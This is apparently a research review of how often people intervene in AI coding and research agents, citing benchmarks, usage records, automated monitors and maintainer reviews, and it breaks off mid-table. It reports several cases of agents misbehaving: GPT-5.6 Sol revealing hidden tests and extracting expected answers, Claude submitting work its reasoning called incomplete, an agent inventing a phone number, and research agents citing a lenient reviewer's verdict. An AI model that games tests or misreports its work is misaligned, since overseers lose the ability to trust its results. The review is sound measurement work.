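On WASP, which tests web-browsing agents on imitations of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia's load was zero with all four models tested. This was easy to achieve because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and could do either without reading any untrusted text. A load of zero also didn't mean that the agent completed its tasks. It failed often, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed only half of the Reddit tasks.

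Simulated approvals work reasonably well for comparing designs, because every design gets the same perfectly cooperative approver. They don't measure how long people would take to answer or whether they would notice a bad action. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who get too many prompts start approving them without thinking, which the developers in Wu's survey admitted doing. The check also covers only security, so a person might still want to be asked about a safe action that rests on a misunderstanding.

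### A live test at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic helper with real engineers. Wink monitors a coding agent for three problems: straying from the instructions, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly misusing tools. When it detects one, it adds a short instruction to the agent's conversation, for instance to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. At Meta, where the researchers work, about 29% of recorded agent runs had at least one of these problems.

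For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for half of the traffic and left it off for the other half. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink on. The p-value was 0.014, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.4% of the time if Wink had no effect. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the real reduction could plausibly be between just under 1% and about 7.5%.

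With a 4.2% reduction, a team that used to intervene 100 times a day now intervenes about 96 times. If each intervention takes five minutes, as in the translation project, the team saves 21 minutes a day. That adds up across the thousands of developers who use the agent, but no single engineer would notice it, and the agent still needs supervision. Nanda and colleagues publish only the relative change, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether engineers typically stepped in once per session or twenty times.

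The paper also reports that agents recovered from 91% of problems in runs where Wink stepped in once, and 79% in runs where it stepped in more often. These figures measure something different from the 4.2%, because a language model judged whether the agent had stopped the specific misbehaviour and made progress in the next 15 steps. The researchers did not compare these agents with agents left alone, and they noticed that some had recovered before a delayed instruction arrived.

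In a separate experiment, Wink found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance, so about four fifths of the problems remained. Each run contributed about five checks, and checks from the same run probably resemble one another, so the result is less certain than the very small p-value suggests.

Engineers couldn't see Wink's instructions, so they can't have intervened less because they knew the agent had a helper. But the test didn't measure whether the finished code was any better. If Wink got an agent moving again in the wrong direction, the engineer might have had nothing to correct during the session and more to repair later. Some of Wink's useful work may even have raised the number of interventions, because an agent that had strayed from its instructions sometimes responded to Wink by stopping to ask the engineer what to do.

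### When the person is wrong

An intervention can also make a run fail. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a program to simulate a user who changes the code while an agent is fixing a bug. The changes were small and plausible but wrong, which the researchers verified by checking that each one broke the known correct solution. Up to three times per run, when the agent reached the relevant code, the program made a change and sent a message saying that the user had made it.

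They tested nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports, three times with the changes and three times without. With the changes, the share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost less than two points each, while Qwen3-Coder fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth, so a ranking of agents that work alone doesn't show how well they work with people.

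The interruption itself did little damage. Across seven models, harmless edits changed the average by only 0.1 points, while the wrong edits lowered it by 7.2 points. In four models, messages without edits had effects between −2 and +3 points.

In 63% of the runs that failed only because of the wrong edits, the agent had left the user's faulty code in place. It's debatable whether this was always the agent's fault, since it is often polite to leave a file alone when someone says they have just changed it. Asking would usually be best, but the agents worked only through a command line and had nobody to ask.

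The 7.7 points measure how well agents cope with bad help, not how often users give it. Real users make many useful changes, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that their own edits are typical. Leading models have also memorised many SWE-bench Verified problems, which may explain some of the stronger models' resilience. On 25 longer tasks from a newer collection, DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 lost ten points and GPT 5.5 lost eight. But neither lost anything on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and these samples are too small to show whether memorisation contributes to the resilience.

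### Do agents ask when they should?

When agents guess silently instead of asking, the intervention count falls, so the count doesn't measure how often agents ask when they need to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took tasks that models could usually solve and removed three to five essential pieces of information from each. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how short a quick stop is. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the missing information.

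The researchers measured recall, the share of missing items the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were about a missing item. They combine the two as

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks fifty questions to find four out of five missing items has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. On the software tasks, the results were:

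| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

These pass rates are generous in counting a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeds, but the test is still harsh because the agent has to find every missing item. Tasks have an average of 3.8 missing items, so an agent with a 35% chance of finding each independently would find them all in only about 2% of attempts. The sharp drop in pass rates therefore exaggerates how bad these agents are at asking for missing information. Recall is the fairer measure, but it's still poor, as every model missed more than 60% of the items.

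The table also shows why a low number of interventions is ambiguous. If each useful question settled one item, GPT-5.4 asked about two questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. GPT-5.4 looks more than twice as autonomous by that measure, but it found fewer of the missing items and passed fewer tasks. An ideal agent would have asked 3.8 questions on average. The agent in the App Store run also guessed instead of asking when it invented a phone number, but that guess was accepted.

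By contrast, in 45% of the cases where Claude failed to do what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Such an agent may need a harness that blocks submission when its reasoning shows that the work is incomplete, whereas GPT-5.4 first has to detect that something is missing.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents on ambiguous instructions and concluded that most lack systematic skills for clarifying them. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed 300 sessions of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none; all three are older models. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for useful questions and small penalties for useless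 ones, and both its questions and its pass rate improved. So a better agent may have a higher intervention count than the version it replaces.

When an agent gets help also matters. In over 6,000 further runs, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at set points. On one benchmark, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded on 40% of tasks. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78%, but those that learned it halfway through succeeded on only 44%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "a tenth of the way" nearly always meant after the first action. On software tasks with a missing rule or limit, agents succeeded 68% of the time when the information came 90% of the way through, compared with 56% without it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

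This suggests that agents should ask everything at the start, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) supports that for new software. Two models each built 100 applications twice, once asking all their questions before coding and once free to ask throughout. For one model, 30 applications passed only when it asked everything first, and seven passed only when it could keep asking. For the other, the figures were 29 and three. However, an agent may not know what to ask until it has examined the available material. In one HiL-Bench test, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing items when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could read the client's materials before asking. The tennis club's agent could likewise read the club's rules, then ask about double bookings before writing any code.

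### The people in these tests

Most of these experiments replaced the person with something simpler:

| Test | What the researchers changed | Who or what played the person |
|---|---|---|
| Kolluri and colleagues | The agent's design | An assumption that every approval is granted |
| Nanda and colleagues | Whether Wink was on | Meta's engineers |
| Tan and colleagues | Whether someone edits the code | A program that makes wrong edits |
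| Trinh and colleagues | Whether the agent gets all the information or must ask | A language model with a list of answers |
| Gulati and colleagues | When missing information arrives | Prepared messages |

The simulated helpers in the last two rows always know the answer and reply at once, whereas a real client may take a day to reply or may never have thought about the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software requests, therefore studies which questions users can answer as well as which information matters most. A real approver who has to understand an action before allowing it will also be slower than one whose approval is assumed, and will sometimes refuse.

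None of the experiments in the table included a public release through a platform with its own rules, or a wait of several days. In the App Store run, at least three of the five interventions came from Apple's rules or happened during the ten-day wait. An agent could get a perfect score on all these benchmarks and still need a person for a release like that.

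## Usage records: how often people step in at work

The makers of coding agents can see how people supervise the agents in real work, while most of the tests in the last section had to simulate that supervision. Their records cover hundreds of thousands of sessions. But users choose their own tasks and settings, so the number of interventions can change for reasons other than how much help the agent needs.

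### Anthropic's records of Claude Code

Anthropic published the largest study of this kind in February 2026. Its basic unit is the turn, which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds. A turn can end because the agent has done what the user wanted, so people don't necessarily have to step in every 45 seconds.

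The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Because it rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The smooth rise does suggest that something besides new models contributed, but it doesn't show how much more autonomy the models could have handled well.

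The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither change would have made the agent worse. Turn length also depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast, so the same unattended work can now be done in a shorter turn.

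Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet users also interrupt more often as they gain experience, from about 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% later on.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once they turn the approval prompts off, they have to interrupt to stop the same mistake. Suppose each turn takes ten actions, about the average in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of Claude Code. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves every action and interrupts five times has intervened 1,005 times, counting each approval. An experienced user with the prompts off might interrupt nine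 times and not intervene otherwise. The interruption rate is nearly twice as high, but the total number of interventions is 99% lower.

Switching the prompts off probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because most experienced users' sessions still have some approvals. If it were the only cause, the averages would require interruption rates as far apart as about 1% in sessions with approvals and 21% in sessions without. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users know better when to step in, and that they may attempt harder tasks. They may also have supervised the agent differently from the start, since they were such heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day.

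Here are the reasons for stopping mentioned earlier, together with the other common ones. After Claude had grouped them, Anthropic merged and renamed some of the groups by hand:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
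| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a login or other access it lacked | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons for interrupting add up to 19%, and none of them implies that the agent did anything wrong. About a third of interruptions had other reasons, which the table omits. The agent might have avoided many of its stops for diagnostic information if its harness had let it run the tests and read the logs itself.

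The two columns come from separate samples, so comparing them doesn't show whether agents or people stop the work more often. Anthropic compared the two rates directly and found that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt. Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic treats this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

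The figure closest to an intervention rate comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell only because people gave up sooner.

The study's main text doesn't define an intervention, and Claude judged which tasks were difficult and which succeeded. The count per session also depends on how much work people put into each session. If an engineer splits a job into two sessions, the count per session halves even though the engineer steps in just as often. The people studied also worked at the company that makes the agent and had four months to get better at using it.

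Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. It could see individual tool calls but couldn't link them into sessions. Claude classified 73% of all calls as involving a person. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic's staff checked Claude's judgements and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, a conversation can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it, with nobody steering the agent. The true shares of visible involvement are therefore probably lower than reported. Anthropic's warning applies to these tool calls, not to the interruption rates in Claude Code. The figures may also miss some involvement, because a customer's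 staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Trust, tasks, defaults and attention

Counts of interruptions and approvals don't measure how much help the agent needed. A user who has seen fifty good results may stop checking, and the count falls although the agent hasn't changed. The same happens if the maker changes the default settings. Since Claude Code's approval prompts are on by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may only be due to people finding the setting.

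The mix of tasks also changes. Anthropic's later study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. If debugging needs more corrections than other work, this shift would have lowered the number of corrections even if the agent had not improved, though more ambitious tasks might have raised it again.

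In that study, one prompt from a user whom Claude rated a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert, which makes experts look 2.4 times as good at getting the agent to work alone. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect what experts work on and which model they use.

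Claude rated users' expertise partly on whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Anyone who used these ratings to test whether experts intervene more would find that they do, partly because of how Claude assigned the ratings.

Differences in attention are harder to correct for, because a log doesn't record what a person failed to notice. In the App Store run, nobody intervened when the agent invented a phone number, because nobody saw it in time. Someone who runs four agents at once will miss more than someone who watches one, and so will have a lower intervention count per agent.

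A controlled test avoids most of these problems. Meta switched its automatic helper Wink on for half of the traffic, so the two halves should have started with about the same trust, tasks, defaults and attention. The months or users compared in usage records may differ in all four.

The records also leave out the runs that matter most for unattended software building. Both of Anthropic's studies analyse interactive sessions of Claude Code, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. The later one excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. If a team trusts its agent enough to run it from a script every night, the data won't include those runs. The average number of interventions in the remaining sessions could then rise, even though the team steps in less.

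In interactive sessions, people still make most of the larger choices. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four turns. Users can therefore interrupt rarely and still give a lot of direction between turns.

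### When users push back after a turn

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) counted some of that direction in *SWE-chat*. They first released their collection of real coding sessions in April 2026, and by September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions with over 229,000 prompts. Other researchers can read this data, unlike Anthropic's.

They distinguish interruptions from pushback. An interruption stops the agent in the middle of a turn, such as when the tennis club's developer stops it while it is writing a payment system. Pushback comes after the turn, when the user's next prompt corrects the work, rejects it or reports that it failed. For example, the agent might say that the calendar is finished, and the developer might reply that it shows the wrong week.

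In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted 4.5% of turns, for a combined 50.2%. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about ten out of eleven of the times users objected to the agent's work or stopped it. The interruption rate is close to what Anthropic found among new users.

Whether pushback counts as an intervention depends on where the run ends. If the run is the whole job, from the first request to finished code, telling the agent that the calendar is wrong clearly counts, because it changes what the agent does next. If every turn is its own run, the complaint comes after one run has ended and starts another. The collection averages nearly 13 prompts per session. At the rates for Claude Code, that would mean about 0.6 interruptions per session, or 6.4 interventions with pushback included.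 Anthropic's figure for its own staff, 3.3 interventions per session, lies between the two, but this could be due to the definition, the staff or the work, so the comparison isn't much use.

Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent failed, because users often objected during sessions that ended reasonably well. The most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but meticulously corrects the agent's work. A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more on a 100-point scale of success. Users' corrections were probably a mix of necessary fixes and matters of taste.

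The pushback rate was also roughly the same however much of the code the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that ended up in the project, a way of working known as vibe coding. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, while the rate of interruptions per turn stayed stable. People pushed back at similar rates but didn't catch problems equally well. An automatic scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in vibe-coded changes as in those that people and agents wrote together.

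Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call this surprising, and Anthropic found the reverse. The results may differ because the studies cover different users and periods, or because Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for credentials and test results, which another classifier might not count as clarification. Nobody has applied one definition to both datasets to check.

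The sample is also unusual, since it consists of developers with public projects who chose to install a logging tool called Entire and publish their sessions. Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters who may not be typical. People who know that strangers can read their prompts may also supervise more carefully. The sessions come from just over 700 projects, so a few very active developers could strongly influence the averages.

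Some failed sessions may be missing as well. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73 to about 59 if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without entering the collection and were scored zero. They don't make the same calculation for pushback. The missing sessions could raise or lower the pushback rate, because some developers might give up after one bad answer without pushing back, and others only after ten corrections.

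Language models labelled the pushback. The researchers chose the model and instructions that agreed best with human experts, and they report moderate to high agreement among the experts across their labelling tasks. This makes the labels more credible, but the pushback rate would still be inflated if the model regularly mistook follow-up questions for complaints.

### OpenAI rates its researchers' tasks

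Two AI companies have also published figures on how much of their own research depends on human help, covering much longer tasks than most Claude Code turns. OpenAI reported in a September 2026 post that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

An agent working as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The post doesn't define an intervention. If the classifier counted every follow-up message as an intervention, it would treat a researcher who changed the goal halfway through the same as one who helped a failing agent.

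The figure also counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with twenty, and it covers only successful tasks. To estimate how often agents succeed alone, we have to multiply the share of successes that had no intervention by the overall success rate. If 60% of these tasks succeeded and more than half of the successes involved an intervention, fewer than 30% of all the tasks succeeded without one. Some of the tasks where people intervened might have succeeded anyway, since people also step in when they don't need to. The figure is good evidence that people are still closely involved in long tasks at OpenAI, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many of those tasks would fail without them.

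OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Since the definition includes human direction, a system can meet it and still need frequent interventions. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

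Researchers already have less time for each agent. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who only supervised agents could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work, and researchers have less time than that because they also do other work. If interventions per task fall while this ratio rises, the cause may be better agents or less supervision.

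People also do much of the work of choosing tasks. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and the company says people set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. An intervention count for a single task doesn't include the time someone spent turning a vague research idea into a task an agent could do.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

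Later in September, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, with the headline figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. In February the share had been below 1%. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement:

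| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has a smaller role or none | Under 10% |

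The AL3 figure comes from subtraction, because Anthropic reports a combined share for work at AL3 or above, which is over 90%. That share includes the 26%, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of the work, which makes the 26% sound additional.

"Leads" describes how the work is divided and doesn't measure how often anyone intervened. The agent building the tennis club's page could complete most of the job from two sentences of instruction and still stop five times for a login, an approval or an answer. Another agent might get an hour of close direction at the start and then finish alone. The first would probably be rated AL4 and the second AL3, although the first needed more interventions during its run.

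Anthropic based the index on internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. The boundary between the two upper levels depends on what the rater considers "close" direction. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. But a consistent bias of that size couldn't explain the whole rise from under 1%. Between February and August, either Claude's role in the work grew a great deal, or the records or the rating method changed considerably.

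In an earlier survey, most Anthropic employees said they used Claude frequently but could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it, and that using it generally involved active supervision and checking. This is consistent with the index. Work that Claude leads still has a supervisor, so employees may not consider it fully delegated, and the agents have improved since the survey.

Automated systems now do some of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in a month, none of which counts as a human intervention. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and only about 50 of these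 reach a person. The number of human interventions can therefore stay low even if agents often try things they shouldn't.

Neither OpenAI's intervention figure nor Anthropic's index comes with an outside check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Apart from any favouritism, if a model misjudges how much human direction a task received, a second copy will probably make the same mistake, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

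An outside reviewer, METR (2026), examined an earlier Anthropic measure, a survey of how its staff used its models, which the company cited in a February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and the survey's framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Those criticisms don't necessarily apply to an index based on work records, but they show that outside review can find several weaknesses in a measure a company has already relied on.

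Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could rate a sample of the work records without seeing Claude's ratings, then count how often the two sets of ratings differ.

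## Checking what unattended runs produced

A run can finish without intervention and still produce unusable software. Someone then has to examine the software to discover this and repair it.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on an agent that worked alone on 18 issues (requests to fix a fault or add a feature) from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness. The projects' maintainers had already resolved the same issues in 1.3 hours on average and had written tests for their solutions. The agent never saw these tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

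METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand. In their judgement, none was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests:

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
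| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. But the sample is small. All 15 were rejected, yet the formula for clean runs, applied to failures, gives a true merge rate that could be as high as 18%. For the four that passed the tests, the rate could be as high as 53%.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken an average of 78 minutes to resolve each issue themselves, so starting from the agent's code would have saved them a little under half their time.

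METR calls its estimates very rough, and the real saving would probably be smaller. Its staff could compare the agent's code with the maintainers' finished solutions. Someone repairing the code at work would have no such solution and would first have to find out what was wrong. If that took 15 minutes per pull request (an invented figure), the total would be 57 minutes, and the saving would drop from 46% to 27%.

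A few interventions during the runs might have taken less time than the repairs afterwards. METR points out that many of the problems are easy to fix individually, for instance by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. Such a reminder takes a few seconds, much less than writing the documentation after the run.

Both projects are large and mature, so documentation and formatting matter more in them than in most software. The tennis club could accept untidy code behind its booking page, but not a missing core function.

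### Has the gap closed with newer models?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections were probably a matter of taste. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

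After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. About 56% of all attempts passed the tests, so the unadjusted gap implies that maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 37% of those that passed. That 37% is a little over half the rate for patches written by people.

Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the agents' adjusted scores too low. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the agents look better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from pull requests can also reject good work because people wrote them to check one particular solution. But when METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid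 one for only one of 27 issues, so such rejections probably don't change the result much.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study is therefore a good model of an unattended run, but not of what agents can do with a few comments from a reviewer.

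METR warns that the two studies aren't strictly comparable, so the drop from 15 rejections out of 15 to about six in ten doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. The human solutions in the later study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier one.

In the later study, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the gap was growing. The evidence is weaker still among models that were the best available at release, where the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. There's no sign that the gap was closing, though the reasons for rejection became less serious. With Claude Opus 4, many outright test failures gave way to patches with poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality.

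Evidence about models since then is indirect. In the discussion of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong, one writer objects that METR's data stop just before a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) supports the view that agents have become more useful. In an earlier trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI from early 2025, but more recent models seem to speed developers up considerably. METR can't say by how much, because some developers refused to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. The developers' times probably include fixing the agents' mistakes. If so, a speed-up means that these repairs now take less time than the agents save.

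After adjusting for differences between agents and projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no significant difference between quarters in the chance that a real project merges an agent's pull request. Developers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide any progress.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more demanding benchmark that tests directly whether code is mergeable. Over 20 maintainers wrote tasks for it and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each score is an average over five attempts, and that an attempt gets zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro does, and that even the most capable models struggle with it. Cognition makes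 the coding agent Devin, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the method looks sound. It also takes a lot of work, because maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which would come to over 4,000 hours for the 100 tasks in the main set.

None of these newer sources measures repair time in minutes. METR's 2026 study asked maintainers how long each review took and how close each patch was to mergeable, but not how long the patch would take to finish. The 42-minute figure is therefore still the best available, but it is for a model from early 2025.

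### Two finished papers, both rejected

Code can be run against tests that somebody else wrote, but an expert may need several days to judge the result of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the second CRUX experiment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which agents attempted the central questions of two unpublished research papers and the papers' own authors graded what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

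One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for analysing tables, no longer resemble the data it started with. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the harness from the App Store run. Each had $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and five days, later extended to six.

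The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty servers, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting complete papers. The researchers list three interventions, none of which supplied research ideas: they fixed a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra day, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The authors of the original papers rejected both results, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so it would have turned them away without a review. The researchers read the logs and identified five causes:

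| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes good research | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the results as conclusive |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Added caveats and made narrower claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
| No return to the start | One agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then kept the same direction for the remaining days |
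| Poor awareness of time and money | Both spent less than half of their model budget; one planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five |
| Drifting from instructions | Both exceeded the length limits, and one never used its paid review |

A human supervisor would have had good reason to step in. Each agent could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished document. This reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents carried on. They also had access to outside reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting all four drafts it received, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The stricter reviewer may not be a good judge either, because it saw only bad papers and nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

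The count of three interventions also does not show how often the harness broke down. The OpenClaw bug crashed the agents' sessions 19 times in all, but those crashes required only one intervention because the harness restarted the agent automatically after the fix. In the App Store run, a single crash also required one intervention.

To check whether OpenClaw or the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Unlike the earlier agents, this one spent its budget too quickly, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset, whereas the others had relied on artificial ones, but most of the earlier failures recurred: the experiments were too small, the paper contributed nothing new, and its figures were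 badly formatted.

Grader bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts, because the agents' own reviewer had raised many of the same objections. But the graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. And two rejections out of two are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Even so, the experiment is convincing evidence that an agent can complete every technical step without help and still fail at the job.

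### Three scores for one model

Evaluators can also disagree about whether a run succeeded even with the tests, the log and the result available. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests in one task and extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer in another. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

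| How METR treats a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
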